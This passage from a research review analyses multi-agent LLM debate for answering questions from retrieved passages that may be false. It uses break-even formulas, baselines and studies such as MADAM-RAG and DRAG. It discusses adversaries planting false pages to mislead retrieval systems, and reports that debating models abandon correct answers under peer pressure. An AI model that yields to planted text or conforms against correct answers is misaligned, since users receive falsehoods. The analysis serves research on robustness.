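A user may not care whether the judge has become sharper or just more lenient, as long as more answers are right. This depends on how many of the passages are false. If a share *p* of them are, overall accuracy is:

(1 − *p*) × clean accuracy + *p* × perturbed accuracy

Suppose that extra rounds raise clean accuracy by *G* points and lower perturbed accuracy by *L* points. Overall accuracy then changes by (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL*. Setting this to zero gives the break-even share of false passages:

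*p\** = *G* / (*G* + *L*)

The longer debate is better when the share of false passages is below the break-even share, *p\**. Going from one round to three, Sonnet 3.7 gained 37.0 points on clean passages and lost 20.3 on perturbed ones, so its *p\** is 37.0 / (37.0 + 20.3), or 65%.

| Model | 1 to 3 rounds: clean gain | 1 to 3 rounds: perturbed loss | Break-even | 3 to 5 rounds: clean gain | 3 to 5 rounds: perturbed loss | Break-even |
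|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 46.6 | 10.0 | 82% | 7.0 | −3.0 | better on both |
| GPT-4o | 26.0 | 11.7 | 69% | 0.0 | 0.3 | no gain |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 39.0 | 4.7 | 89% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 37.0 | 20.3 | 65% | 0.7 | 5.3 | 11% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 35.7 | 7.3 | 83% | 1.0 | 2.7 | 27% |

Three rounds should usually beat one, because few search systems in use are wrong 65% of the time. There is much less reason to run five. With the two extra rounds, Sonnet answered two more clean questions correctly but sixteen fewer perturbed ones, and even if every passage were correct, those rounds would add less than a point of accuracy. The break-even shares for these last rounds are only rough because they are based on so few questions.

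*Don't Pick a Winner* proves a general version of this result. If a method ignores how often passages are right, its score plotted against that frequency is a straight line. The lines for one-round and three-round debate cross at the break-even share. A system that used the frequency optimally would score at least as high as either line everywhere. Because the lines cross, a benchmark's mix of passages can determine which method scores best. On the full ClashEval benchmark, where 89% of the records are perturbed, one round would beat three on four of the models and roughly tie on Haiku.

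The proof makes the strong assumption that false passages are equally deceptive wherever the system is used. This matters here because subtle errors caused most of the harm. If every false year were off by only 20, the break-even share between one round and three would fall to 54% for Sonnet and 55% for GPT-4o. If every false year were off by 200, it would be 76% for both.

The real share of false passages is hard to determine. *Don't Pick a Winner* cites a finding that 57% of web queries retrieve paragraphs that contradict one another. Some of those paragraphs must be wrong, but the figure doesn't show how often a model relies on a wrong one.

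### When believing a falsehood costs more

So far, a wrong answer has counted the same whether it came from the passage or from memory. This is often unrealistic, because a model's own mistakes are haphazard, while someone who plants a false page chooses what the reader will be told. If losing a correct answer to a false passage is *w* times as bad as missing a correction, the break-even share becomes *G* / (*G* + *wL*). The table applies this formula to the step from one round to three.

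| Model | Equal cost | Five times the cost | Twenty times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82% | 48% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 69% | 31% | 10% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 89% | 63% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 65% | 27% | 8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 83% | 49% | 20% |

Three rounds are still the better choice when the documents are trustworthy, even at twenty times the cost. Sonnet's 8% is uncomfortably low for the open web, or wherever someone has a reason to plant false pages.

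These figures also overstate the benefit of the longer debate. When the model's memory is wrong and the passage is false, a judge that switches from the remembered answer to the passage's answer leaves accuracy unchanged, since both are wrong, but the user now believes the planted value. About half of GPT-4o's and Sonnet's debates over false passages were probably of this kind, so if the harm comes from planted values, the true break-even shares are lower.

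Larger penalties for wrong answers also make it more attractive to give no answer. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses a point and no answer scores zero, so a system should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. If a wrong answer lost five points, the threshold would be 83%. The judge in these debates had to pick a winner no matter how unsure it was.

### Debate compared with no debate

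*More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), an evaluation of debate between copies of one model, cautions that isolating the effect of debate requires a control in which a single copy does the same task. Zhou and colleagues ran three such controls. In few-shot prompting, the model sees four worked examples, reads the passage and answers. In Self-Ask, it writes and answers a sub-question before giving its final answer. In Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), it answers, lists the faults in its answer and revises the answer. The table gives clean accuracy followed by perturbed accuracy, in percent.

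| Model | Few-shot | Self-Ask | RCI | Naive debate | Judge debate, 3 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3 / 9.0 | 95.0 / 14.7 | 96.7 / 12.3 | 98.3 / 20.3 | 83.3 / 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 / 42.3 | 97.0 / 31.7 | 91.7 / 22.3 | 97.3 / 44.3 | 96.0 / 45.7 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7 / 16.3 | 98.0 / 21.7 | 93.3 / 22.0 | 98.7 / 29.7 | 94.7 / 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7 / 43.0 | 97.0 / 45.3 | 95.0 / 22.7 | 98.0 / 47.3 | 98.7 / 30.0 |
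| Llama 3.3-70B | 98.7 / 9.7 | 98.3 / 23.7 | 95.0 / 25.0 | 98.7 / 22.3 | 92.3 / 28.3 |

For Sonnet 3.7, the three-round debate was not worth running, because few-shot prompting had the same accuracy on clean passages and got 39 more of the 300 perturbed questions right. The case for debate is strongest with Llama, where it nearly tripled perturbed accuracy but lowered clean accuracy by 6.3 points. By the break-even formula, that tradeoff is worthwhile if more than 25% of passages are false. The threshold is 48% for Haiku, 49% for GPT-4o and 76% for GPT-3.5. Even Llama could get most of the benefit from Self-Ask, which needs only one copy of the model and lowered its clean accuracy by almost nothing.

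Wu and colleagues used a control that helps to show whether a method can tell correct passages from misleading ones or only trusts passages less overall. Their probability rule sometimes restores the model's prior answer, the one it gave without the passage. They compared this rule with restoring prior answers at random, at a rate that produced the same prior bias. Random replacement reached 57.5% accuracy and the rule reached 75.4%, so the rule was picking the right cases.

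Debate can be compared in a similar way with a baseline that replaces randomly chosen few-shot answers with answers from memory until clean accuracy falls to the level of the three-round debate. GPT-4o's perturbed accuracy would be about 43% under this baseline, against 45.7% for the debate. The figures are 19% and 21.7% for Haiku, and 14% and 14.0% for GPT-3.5. All three differences are within sampling error. Sonnet's debate did much worse than random swapping (30.0% against 43%), and only Llama's did clearly better (28.3% against 12% to 15%, depending on how often its answers from memory are correct). On this evidence, only Llama's three-round judge was better than chance at choosing when to overrule the passage.

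For the stronger models, GPT-4o and Sonnet, criticism alone (RCI) cut perturbed accuracy to about 22%, roughly half of what they achieved by reading and answering.

Naive debate did best overall. With equal numbers of clean and perturbed passages, it matched or beat the three-round judge debate on every model, although its lead on Llama was negligible. But the agents may not have debated much. All three ran at temperature zero, so with identical prompts they should nearly always have agreed from the start, which would have ended the debate. Zhou and colleagues don't report how many debates went further, so naive debate's advantage over few-shot prompting may come from the prompt's wording.

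*Debate or Vote* (2025) supports the same suspicion. It found that a simple majority vote among independent answers accounts for most of the gains that researchers had credited to debate. Voting alone raised the average score of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, from 72.1% to 76.9% over seven benchmarks. These were general benchmarks without misleading passages, and voting helps less when every voter has read the same false text.

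A more recent paper, *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), imitates a judge debate with a single model and one prompt. The model extracts the passage's answer, states its own, looks for the premises behind any conflict and then decides. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, accuracy on 2,250 adversarial records ranged from 69.9% to 88.0%, depending on the kind of error. The method clearly beat the alternatives on swapped names and logical contradictions, but its lead on shifted dates, the closest match to the debates over census years, was within the margin of error. A model that simply rejected more passages, correct or not, could also do well on these records, so scores on correct passages are needed to show that the method improves judgement.

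## Why would a short debate favour memory and a longer one the passage?

Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's shift from memory to the passage, but neither they nor anyone else has tested its cause. Their scores best fit an explanation in which the first round pushes the judge towards memory, probably because an agent now argues for the prior answer, and later rounds mostly undo this push. Most of the other evidence comes from debates about maths and multiple-choice questions with no retrieved passage, so it supports an explanation only by analogy.

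### A push towards memory that wears off

GPT-4o's clean accuracy was 99.3% without debate, 70.0% after one round and 96.0% after three. Its perturbed accuracy was 42.3%, 57.3% and 45.7%. The judge therefore followed the passage less often after one round, but after three it followed the passage almost as often as it had without debate.

After five rounds, four of the five models still had lower clean accuracy and higher perturbed accuracy than with no debate. Their drift towards the passage may just be the first round's effect wearing off. But Sonnet 3.7's perturbed accuracy ended at 24.7%, far below the 43.0% it scored without debate, so something besides the passage itself must have pushed its judge further towards the passage.

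The first round also made the judge's accuracy depend much less on the size of the error. Without debate, GPT-4o was right on 23% of the perturbed questions when the false year was off by 20, and on 62% when it was off by 200. After one round, the figures were 57% and 60%. If the judge had been weighing the passage, it should have rejected the large error more easily, so it seems to have relied on memory and made little use of what the passage claimed. By round five, the gap had partly returned, at 33% and 55%.

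Some part of the debate format must cause the first-round push towards memory, and the other methods in the same experiment help to identify which part. Self-Ask and naive debate both kept clean accuracy at 95% or more, so neither an extra reasoning step nor several copies of a model are enough to make it reject correct passages. Asking a model to criticise its own answer lowered clean accuracy more, but it stayed above 91%. Only the judge debate obtains the prior answer separately, shows it to the judge and tells a debater to defend it. In a naive debate every copy reads the passage before it first answers, so the prior answer may never come up.

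Seeing the prior answer could be enough by itself, as the finding about distractors in *Task Matters* suggests. But without a verdict on the opening answers alone, the scores can't separate the effect of seeing the prior answer from that of reading a defence of it. The worked examples in the no-debate prompt may also have encouraged copying from the passage.

### Beliefs the judge shares with the memory side

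If the model wrongly remembers the Lukhi census as 1996, the judge may find the debater arguing for 1996 convincing simply because the judge is a copy of the same model and has the same false memory.

Estornell and Liu, in *Multi-LLM Debate* (2024), put this idea into mathematical form. They assume that every text expresses an underlying concept, and that a model infers the concept from what it reads and then answers from it. Write *x* for the question, *φ* for the model's weights and settings, *z*₁ to *z*ₙ for the responses in the last round, and *θ* for a concept. The chance of a new response *z′* is then

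P(*z′* | *z*₁ … *z*ₙ, *x*, *φ*) ∝ Σ_θ P(*z′* | *θ*, *φ*) · P(*x* | *θ*, *φ*) · P(*θ* | *φ*) · ∏ⱼ P(*zⱼ* | *θ*, *φ*)

The first three factors describe what the model would say on its own. The last factor is the skew caused by the other responses, which gives more weight to concepts that make those responses likely. Each response enters the product separately, so five statements of the same answer count five times, even if the last four add no new information.

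Estornell and Liu derive three results from this:

- With identical models, the chance that a round changes the concept they find most likely approaches zero as the number of models grows.
- If enough responses share a concept, that concept alone determines the next response, and the question itself stops mattering.
- The more models share a misconception, the lower the expected accuracy at the end of the debate. A model has a misconception if a false concept seems to it to explain more than half of the relevant questions better than the true one.

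They add that more models are unlikely to cure a shared misconception, since different models learn from much the same data.

When the passage is clean and the model's prior answer is wrong, all three copies start the debate from the same wrong answer, and only the passage contradicts it. That could help explain the first-round result, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the model started from the same wrong answer when it read the passage without a debate, and it dropped that answer almost every time.

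The false beliefs were probably not strong either. Zhou and colleagues asked the models each question 32 times without the passage and grouped the questions by how often the answer was right. Without debate, a model followed even a badly wrong passage more than 70% of the time on questions it had rarely or never answered correctly, and most wrong prior answers come from these questions. A few of the false beliefs may still have been firm, because a model that gives the same wrong answer 32 times also counts as never right. Yet by the earlier estimate for GPT-4o, the one-round judge rejected about 60% of the correct passages that contradicted a wrong prior answer.

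The theorems don't fit the later rounds well. According to them, a group of identical models should settle on one concept and keep it, but this judge changed sides. However, the first two results describe what happens as the number of models or responses keeps growing, and this debate has only two debaters, who are told to disagree. One of Estornell and Liu's remedies, passing on only the responses that differ most from one another, would do little here because the debate already consists of two opposing answers.

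### Why average belief should stay where it is

The theory in *Debate or Vote* makes the shift harder to explain, because it implies that debate should not move average belief in either direction. Each agent in this theory has a weight for every possible answer, and its belief in an answer is that answer's share of the total weight. The agent draws its reply at random, with probabilities that on average match its beliefs. After each round it counts the replies, including its own, and adds one to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it. (Formally, the weights are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, and adding the counts is a Bayesian update.)

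Suppose three identical agents each put a weight of 3 on 2006 and 1 on 1966, so that their belief in 2006 is 75%. On average, 2.25 of their three replies will be 2006. The new weight on 2006 will then average 5.25 out of a total of 7, which is still 75%. For a belief *p*, a total weight *S* and *N* agents, the general form is:

E[new belief] = (*pS* + *pN*) / (*S* + *N*) = *p*

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. A single debate can move far towards the truth or away from it, but the average over many debates stays the same. This result requires each agent to read replies from agents that have, on average, the same belief as it does. Identical agents that all read one another meet this condition, but agents arranged in a line or a ring that read only their neighbours may not.

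*Debate or Vote* cites average agent accuracy over five rounds as evidence and calls the curves essentially flat. Many of them are, such as Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on a test of everyday inference, which went from 79.0% to 78.7%. On formal logic, though, its accuracy fell in every round, from 49.4% to 40.5%, which is hard to call flat even with only 126 questions. A more direct check, also on formal logic but with agents that read only some of the other agents' responses, compared accuracy in one round with the average of five reruns of the next and found differences of at most 2.3 points.

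The judge debates don't behave like a martingale, in which belief is expected to stay the same on average, since all five models moved towards the passage between one round and three. Accuracy could still change while average belief stayed the same, because a judge that always picks the likelier answer can change its verdict after a small shift in belief. But if a judge's belief in the passage's answer were just below 50%, it would be about as likely to fall as to rise, so chance movements could not take Sonnet's estimated acceptance of correct passages from 27% to 97%.

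The theory suggests that a debate could drift towards an answer if the agents holding it refuse to give it up. *Debate or Vote* tested a version in which any agent that reached the right answer kept it for the rest of the debate. Accuracy on formal logic after five rounds was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% without this rule, because right answers could accumulate while wrong ones could still change. The method can't be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answer in advance.

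In a judge debate, both sides are instructed to keep defending their answers. Suppose the judge starts with a weight of 3 on memory and 1 on the passage, and each round adds 1 to both. The passage's share of the total weight rises from 25% to 33% after one round, 40% after three and 43% after five. It approaches 50% but never reaches it, so the judge continues to favour memory. For the share to pass 50%, the passage side's turns must count for more than the memory side's, or the memory side must sometimes give in. If the memory side gives in from the second round onwards, both sides' turns add to the passage's weight, and its share reaches 50% in round two and 60% in round three.

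### Quotation against assertion

A debater for the context answer can quote the passage and add new details in each turn. In the Lukhi debate, it can cite the census, the population of 35 and whatever else the text says about the village. The debater for the prior answer has only a year, 2006, and nothing to back it up. After one exchange the two sides look fairly evenly matched because each has made one claim. After three, the context debater has given several details, while the other has only repeated the year.

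The details don't bear on the year, and a perturbed passage keeps them all, so the debater can quote true statements throughout in support of a false answer. If quotations persuade the judge, they should therefore increase acceptance of both correct and false passages. This matches the finding that later rounds changed how readily the judge accepted passages more clearly than how well it told correct ones from false ones.

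Estornell and Liu's formula shows how a small advantage per turn could build up, if it also applies to a judge that reads the whole transcript. Suppose the judge favours memory by 3 to 1 after the opening answers, and each round then has one turn for memory, which doubles those odds, and one for the passage, which divides them by three. The odds are 2 to 1 for memory after one round, about even after three, and about 5 to 2 for the passage after five. A perfect reasoner would not give a repeated quotation extra weight, but in the formula every turn counts as new evidence, and a language model may well treat repetition the same way.

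This mechanism can't explain why the first round pushed the judge toward memory. If each turn has a constant effect, the odds can move in only one direction, but the judge went from the passage to memory and back. The mechanism is also a guess about what the debaters wrote, because Zhou and colleagues don't analyse the transcripts. Their paper leaves unclear whether the memory side could see the passage. If it could, it was able to do more than simply assert its answer.

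### Debaters who give in

Language models tend to agree with the people they talk to, and may do the same with one another. If the debater defending the prior answer concedes in the second or third round, the judge reads a transcript in which both sides support the passage. Zhou and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, studied how debaters change their answers when they aren't assigned one to defend. They put GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B into groups of three, in ten combinations, and compared a majority vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Each result averages five runs of 100 questions. On CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups did worse after debating, by between 0.8 and 8.0 points. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, seven groups did worse, and the accuracy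 of the group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40.0% to 28.0%. On school maths problems, six groups improved.

The groups made of three copies of one model are the closest to Zhou and colleagues' set-up.

| Three copies of | CommonSenseQA, before → after | MMLU, before → after | School maths, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
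| Mistral-7B | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

The strongest model's accuracy hardly changed, while that of the two weaker models mostly fell. Many of these scores have standard errors of about two points or more, so some of the smaller losses could be noise.

Across the groups, agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. This alone doesn't show pressure to agree, because random switching could produce the same pattern. If 80% of answers start out right and agents switch at random a tenth of the time, 8% of answers will go from right to wrong and at most 2% the other way. Stronger evidence is that an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent shared it, and that agents which held out in the first round often gave way in the second. Wynn and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Yao and others, in which disagreement declined as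 debates went on and accuracy tended to decline with it.

In a judge debate, each debater is the only one defending its answer, and Wynn's agents gave way most in that situation. But both sides face this pressure equally, so concessions would move the judge towards the passage only if the memory side conceded more often, perhaps because it had less to say. This explanation therefore probably depends on the advantage that the passage side gets from quotation.

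Wynn and colleagues promised the agents a reward for each correct answer and told them to maximise it. The agents still gave up correct answers about as often as they did without these instructions, and in many cases more often.

### Errors carried over from earlier rounds

A false statement in one round becomes part of what every agent reads in the next. Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate with Memory Masking*, call these earlier responses "memories", meaning text in the prompt, not parametric knowledge. They assume that an agent answers correctly with probability *p* when it works alone, and with probability e^(−*αN*ₑ) after reading a round that contained *N*ₑ wrong responses. The constant *α* measures how easily errors mislead the agent. Under this model, an agent is certain to be right after reading a round with no wrong responses.

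If *N* agents first answer alone, averaging over the number of errors they might make gives each agent's expected accuracy in the second round:

(*p* + (1 − *p*)e^(−*α*))^*N*

For three agents that are each right 70% of the time, this comes to 78% if *α* is 0.3 and 58% if it is 0.8. So the same debate can help or harm, depending on how well the agents resist one another's mistakes.

The model doesn't transfer well to a judge debate. When either memory or the passage is right, every round contains one right answer and one wrong one, so a judge that reacted only to the latest round would do equally well at any debate length. A judge that reacted to the whole transcript would see more wrong statements as the debate went on, and would get worse on perturbed passages. It would also get worse on clean passages, because there the memory side keeps repeating a wrong answer, but accuracy on clean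 passages rose steeply. Carried-over errors may add to the loss on perturbed passages, but they don't explain the larger gain on clean ones.

Tian and colleagues' remedy is to remove doubtful responses before the next round. In one version, an agent marks each response as right, wrong or uncertain, and the next round omits those marked wrong. The other version keeps only the response with the lowest perplexity, meaning the one whose wording is most predictable to the model. They tested both with three agents and two rounds.

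The results were mixed. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the perplexity version raised accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 71.2% to 80.2%, and on MMLU-Pro from 34.2% to 37.0%. With the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, both versions lowered accuracy on school maths from 91.8% to 89.0%. The perplexity version also lowered the MATH accuracy of QwQ-32B, the strongest model in the test, from 79.2% to 75.0%. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a plain vote among six independent answers, as many as the debate produced, beat the best masked debate on MATH (82.0%) and MMLU-Pro (41.4%).

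Masking would face two further obstacles with retrieved text. The agent has to recognise an error before it can remove it, and a census date that is off by 40 years offers few signs that it is wrong. Even if the agent removed every response that repeated the false date, the judge could still read it in the passage.

### Speaking order

If the judge gives more weight to whoever speaks first, or last, one side has an advantage unrelated to its case. *When Order Matters* (Xu, Hooi and Qiao, 2026) measured this kind of effect in groups of one stronger model and two copies of a weaker one. The agents spoke in turn for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer. Each debate was run twice, once with the stronger model speaking first and once with it speaking last, for ten pairings of models on four multiple-choice tests with 798 questions in all.

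They measured influence on the questions, about 45% of the total, where the stronger and weaker models had given different answers alone and the group ended up with one of the two. The stronger model won substantially fewer of these disagreements when it spoke last, which made the groups less accurate. Part of this may be a majority effect, because a stronger model that speaks last has already read two replies, which often agree. A debate between two sides has no such majority.

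Studies disagree about the effect of order. Xu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Zhang and others in which agents read a set of finished opinions and were influenced more by the later ones. A judge that reads a completed transcript is closer to that situation than to a live discussion, so the last speaker may have the advantage.

The speaking order in Zhou and colleagues' judge debates is unknown. In a variant they designed themselves, the critic of the passage speaks first in each round after the opening statements, and the passage's defender replies. If the ordinary judge debates worked the same way, the defender had the last word whether the debate lasted one round or five. A fixed order can favour one side, but it can't by itself make the judge switch sides as the debate gets longer.

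Xu and colleagues' other experiment is more relevant to concession. They prompted some agents to be less agreeable, and those agents gained influence. When the stronger model spoke last, accuracy improved most if that model alone was less agreeable. Stubbornness evidently affects who wins a debate between language models, but whether it helps depends on whether the stubborn side is more often right.

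### Errors that give the critic nothing to attack

The debater arguing for memory can easily object to a passage that dates a census to 2106, but has no easy objection to one that dates it to 1966. A correct passage is also hard to object to, so a judge that sees only the arguments can't tell it from a subtly false one. This would explain why the losses in longer debates came mostly from small errors, and also why clean accuracy rose.

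A sensible judge might even treat the lack of a good objection as evidence that a passage is true. Suppose half of all passages are false, and the critic has a 30% chance in each round of exposing a false one. If the critic has found nothing after one round, the chance that the passage is false drops to 41%. After three rounds it is 26%, and after five 14%. This reasoning is sound for errors that a critic could find. For an error that no critic could find, the chance should stay at 50%, but the judge can't know which kind it faces.

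Scores on the largest errors did not improve in longer debates, although the same reasoning predicts that they should, since the critic has more chances to notice a blatant error. The critics seem to have spotted an impossible date immediately or not at all. The difference between small and large errors also existed before any debate (23% and 62% for GPT-4o), so for most models the later rounds may only have restored the way the model reads a passage on its own.

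Sonnet 3.7's results are still hard to explain. When the false year was off by 20 years, it got 26.7% of the questions right without debate and 3.3% after five rounds. A lack of objections, a series of accurate quotations or a debater that gave up could have reassured its judge, and the published scores are consistent with all three explanations.

### Experiments that would separate the causes

Each explanation predicts a different response to some small change in the debate.

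| Change | Result that would support an explanation |
|---|---|
| Ask the judge to rule on the opening answers, before any exchange | If it already rejects correct passages, seeing the prior answer is enough to cause the first-round push |
| Use a judge from another model family that has a different answer in memory | If it rejects fewer correct passages after one round, shared beliefs matter |
| Give the memory side an invented document to quote | If the drift towards the passage stops, quotation causes it |
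| Leave out debates in which the memory side concedes | If the drift disappears, concessions cause it |
| Swap the order of the debaters | If the scores change at every length, order gives one side a fixed advantage |
| Add an obvious slip to a subtly false passage, away from the answer | If the judge now rejects the passage, the critic had lacked a target |

The first and fourth would be the easiest, since anyone with the original transcripts could do both without running a new debate. The comparison of judges needs the most care, because a judge from another model family may also be better or worse at reading arguments. A fair test would compare judges of similar ability on questions where one has the same wrong answer in memory as the debater and the other does not.

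## Do other debate designs show the same trade-off?

Two other debate designs for retrieved evidence behave differently from the judge debate, although neither study measured both errors at every debate length. In MADAM-RAG, where each agent reads its own document, more rounds made the system more cautious. In DRAG, where one debater has the passages and the other has none, most of the benefit appeared before the debaters had read each other's answers. Studies of debate without retrieved text also provide some evidence about debate length, but nearly all report a single score.

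In MADAM-RAG and DRAG, unlike in Zhou and colleagues' work, the opening answers count as round one, so three rounds contain only two exchanges.

### One agent for each document

Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, designed MADAM-RAG for searches that return several documents in disagreement. The agents are copies of one model, and the debate runs as a loop:

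1. Each agent reads the question and one document, then gives an answer with an explanation.
2. An aggregator, which is another call to a language model, reads these responses but not the documents. It writes a combined answer and its reasons.
3. Each agent looks at its document again together with the aggregator's answer and reasons, and keeps or changes its own answer.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until no agent changes its answer, or until the third round is over. The aggregator's last answer goes to the user.

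Write *q* for the question, *dᵢ* for the document of agent *i*, *rᵢ*(*t*) for that agent's response in round *t*, and *y*(*t*) and *e*(*t*) for the aggregator's answer and explanation. With *L* as the model:

- First round: *rᵢ*(1) = *L*(*q*, *dᵢ*)
- Later rounds: *rᵢ*(*t*) = *L*(*q*, *dᵢ*, *y*(*t* − 1), *e*(*t* − 1))
- Stop when *rᵢ*(*t*) = *rᵢ*(*t* − 1) for every agent

The agents therefore learn about one another only through the aggregator's summary.

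Wang and colleagues illustrate the loop with the question of when Michael Jordan was born. One document gives 1963 for the basketball player, and another gives 1956 for a professor of the same name. A third has been altered to give 1998 for the player, and a fourth has no birth year. The correct answer lists 1963 and 1956 and leaves out 1998.

Wang and colleagues tested the system on two kinds of conflict. They used 1,000 items from FaithEval, which Ming and others released in 2024. FaithEval contains 4,992 pairs of questions and texts, according to *aiXamine* (2025), a suite of safety tests that includes it. The items came from the part in which, as *HalluLens* (2025) describes it, different documents support different answers. FaithEval's scoring accepts a reply such as "the sources disagree", but Wang and colleagues required the correct answer and no false one, so that reply would fail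 their test.

They built the second test, RAMDocs, themselves. Its 500 questions average 2.2 valid answers each, because several people or places share a name. Each question comes with an average of 5.5 documents, of which 3.8 support a valid answer, 1.1 are irrelevant and 0.6 contain a planted falsehood, so at least 39% of the questions have no false document.

On FaithEval, Llama 3.3-70B scored 26.7% without documents, 27.3% with all the documents in one prompt and 43.1% with MADAM-RAG. GPT-4o-mini did worse with the documents in one prompt (21.0%) than without documents (31.0%), and reached 38.5% with MADAM-RAG. The gains on RAMDocs were smaller. Llama rose from 32.6% with all the documents in one prompt to 34.4% with MADAM-RAG.

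### What more rounds did in MADAM-RAG

To separate the effect of the rounds from that of the aggregator, Wang and colleagues ran Llama for one, two and three rounds, with and without the aggregator. Without it, they joined the agents' answers into one list, and accuracy on FaithEval rose by 21.1 points between the first round and the third.

That rise probably started at 3.0%, not the 30.0% printed in the paper. The full system scored 43.1%, and subtracting the 19 points added by the aggregator and the 21.1 added by the extra rounds leaves 3.0%. A score near zero is also plausible because an agent that has read only the false document will usually repeat its false answer, and a list with any false answer counts as wrong. For the score to reach 24.1% by round three, agents holding false documents must have abandoned their answers on about a fifth of the questions.

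With the aggregator, accuracy started at 37.8% and rose by only 5.3 points, slightly more than the 4.3 points that chance could explain. The aggregator had already discarded many false answers in round one.

RAMDocs gives a better view of the two errors because Wang and colleagues scored both precision and recall on it. Precision is the share of the system's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct answers that the system gives. With the aggregator, precision rose from 67.4% to 68.5% and then 68.6% as rounds increased, while recall fell slightly, so the system repeated fewer false answers but left out more true ones. With the judge, more rounds led the system to accept more of both. The aggregator's 1.2-point rise in precision over 500 questions could easily be noise, so the FaithEval result is stronger evidence that debate with an aggregator helps a system discard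 falsehoods.

### The true document beside the false one

The most obvious explanation is that MADAM-RAG's agents usually have a true document to counter the false one. In a judge debate, the debater arguing from memory has no source to quote, but a MADAM-RAG agent with the true page on Michael Jordan can quote his birth year as 1963 when another document gives 1998.

Another of Wang and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation. They took 200 questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added one, two or three documents that supported the same false answer. Accuracy fell for every method as more false documents were added, by 46% for the single prompt, though MADAM-RAG stayed ahead. The balance of evidence therefore affected accuracy, but they didn't vary the number of rounds in this test.

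However, a true document isn't enough by itself. On FaithEval, the single prompt contained the same true documents, and Llama did no better with them than from memory. Giving each document its own agent must have helped, perhaps because the model then has to state what each source claims before weighing them. The aggregator's instructions may also have helped, because Wang and colleagues included the Michael Jordan example, which shows the false answer 1998 being rejected. But the single prompt included the same example, so it can't explain the difference between the two methods.

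Separate agents could also protect a falsehood, because a lone agent can keep an unpopular answer in the debate whether or not it is true. In another test, Wang and colleagues supported one correct answer with a single document and a second correct answer with up to three. The single prompt increasingly dropped the answer with less support, while MADAM-RAG dropped it less often.

Removing the true documents would directly test whether extra rounds still make the system cautious, but nobody seems to have tried this. With one retrieved passage, as in the Lukhi census question, MADAM-RAG would have one agent and no opponent, so it offers no obvious protection in the situation the judge debate was built for.

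*Tool-MAD* (2026), a fact-checking system, also gives its debaters different evidence, by having one search a fixed collection and the other search the web. Both can rewrite their queries in each round, so a longer debate can include documents that were absent from a shorter one. The developers chose three rounds to balance performance and cost.

### One debater with the passages and one without

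*Removal of Hallucination on Hallucination* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DRAG, a two-stage design that is closer to the judge debate. In the first stage, a proponent defends the current search queries, a challenger proposes better ones and a judge chooses. This stage averaged only 1.2 to 1.6 rounds, and most questions kept their original query.

The second stage is the response debate. The proponent answers from the retrieved passages, while the challenger answers from memory without seeing them. In later rounds, each reads the other's last answer and revises its own. A judge then picks between their final answers. According to Hu and colleagues' formula, this judge sees neither the passages nor the earlier rounds, whereas Zhou and colleagues' judge reads the passage and the whole transcript.

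Hu and colleagues ran the response debate for zero to four rounds with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on 500 questions from each of five datasets. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly correct. Questions in the last two datasets need facts from more than one source.

| Response-debate rounds | NQ | TriviaQA | PopQA | 2Wiki | HotpotQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
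| 0 (no response debate) | 38.2 | 57.2 | 39.6 | 16.0 | 28.2 | 35.8 |
| 1 (opening answers only) | 37.6 | 62.4 | 39.2 | 27.8 | 33.4 | 40.1 |
| 2 | 38.2 | 60.2 | 38.8 | 28.2 | 31.2 | 39.3 |
| 3 | 36.8 | 60.8 | 38.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 39.2 |
| 4 | 37.0 | 60.6 | 38.8 | 27.2 | 31.0 | 38.9 |

The whole average gain came in round one, when the judge compared two answers written independently. Zhou and colleagues never collected a verdict on opening answers. Some of the gain may come from longer reasoning rather than from having a second answer. The debaters in Hu and colleagues' worked example reason at length before answering, which would help most on questions that combine several facts, such as those in 2Wiki, where the gain was largest.

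After round one, the average score fell by 1.2 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to "problem drift", a term from earlier work for discussions that wander from the original question. They suggest that too many rounds add needless complexity and conflicting viewpoints, but they don't count how often this happened, and the decline is small enough that it could be due to chance. On TriviaQA, where they see the effect most clearly, the score fell from 62.4% to 60.2%, a difference of 11 questions. The score on 2Wiki didn't fall until round four.

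Hu and colleagues also report accuracy on the questions whose passages lacked the correct answer, for four of the datasets. Subtracting those from the totals gives the accuracy on the remaining questions, assuming that both sets of figures come from the same runs. (For HotpotQA they print 331 questions without the answer, but their percentages fit 311, which the calculation uses.)

| Dataset | Answer in the passages: no response debate → 3 rounds | Answer missing: no response debate → 3 rounds |
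|---|---|---|
| NQ | 51.5% → 49.0% | 3.6% → 5.0% |
| TriviaQA | 81.5% → 78.1% | 12.5% → 29.0% |
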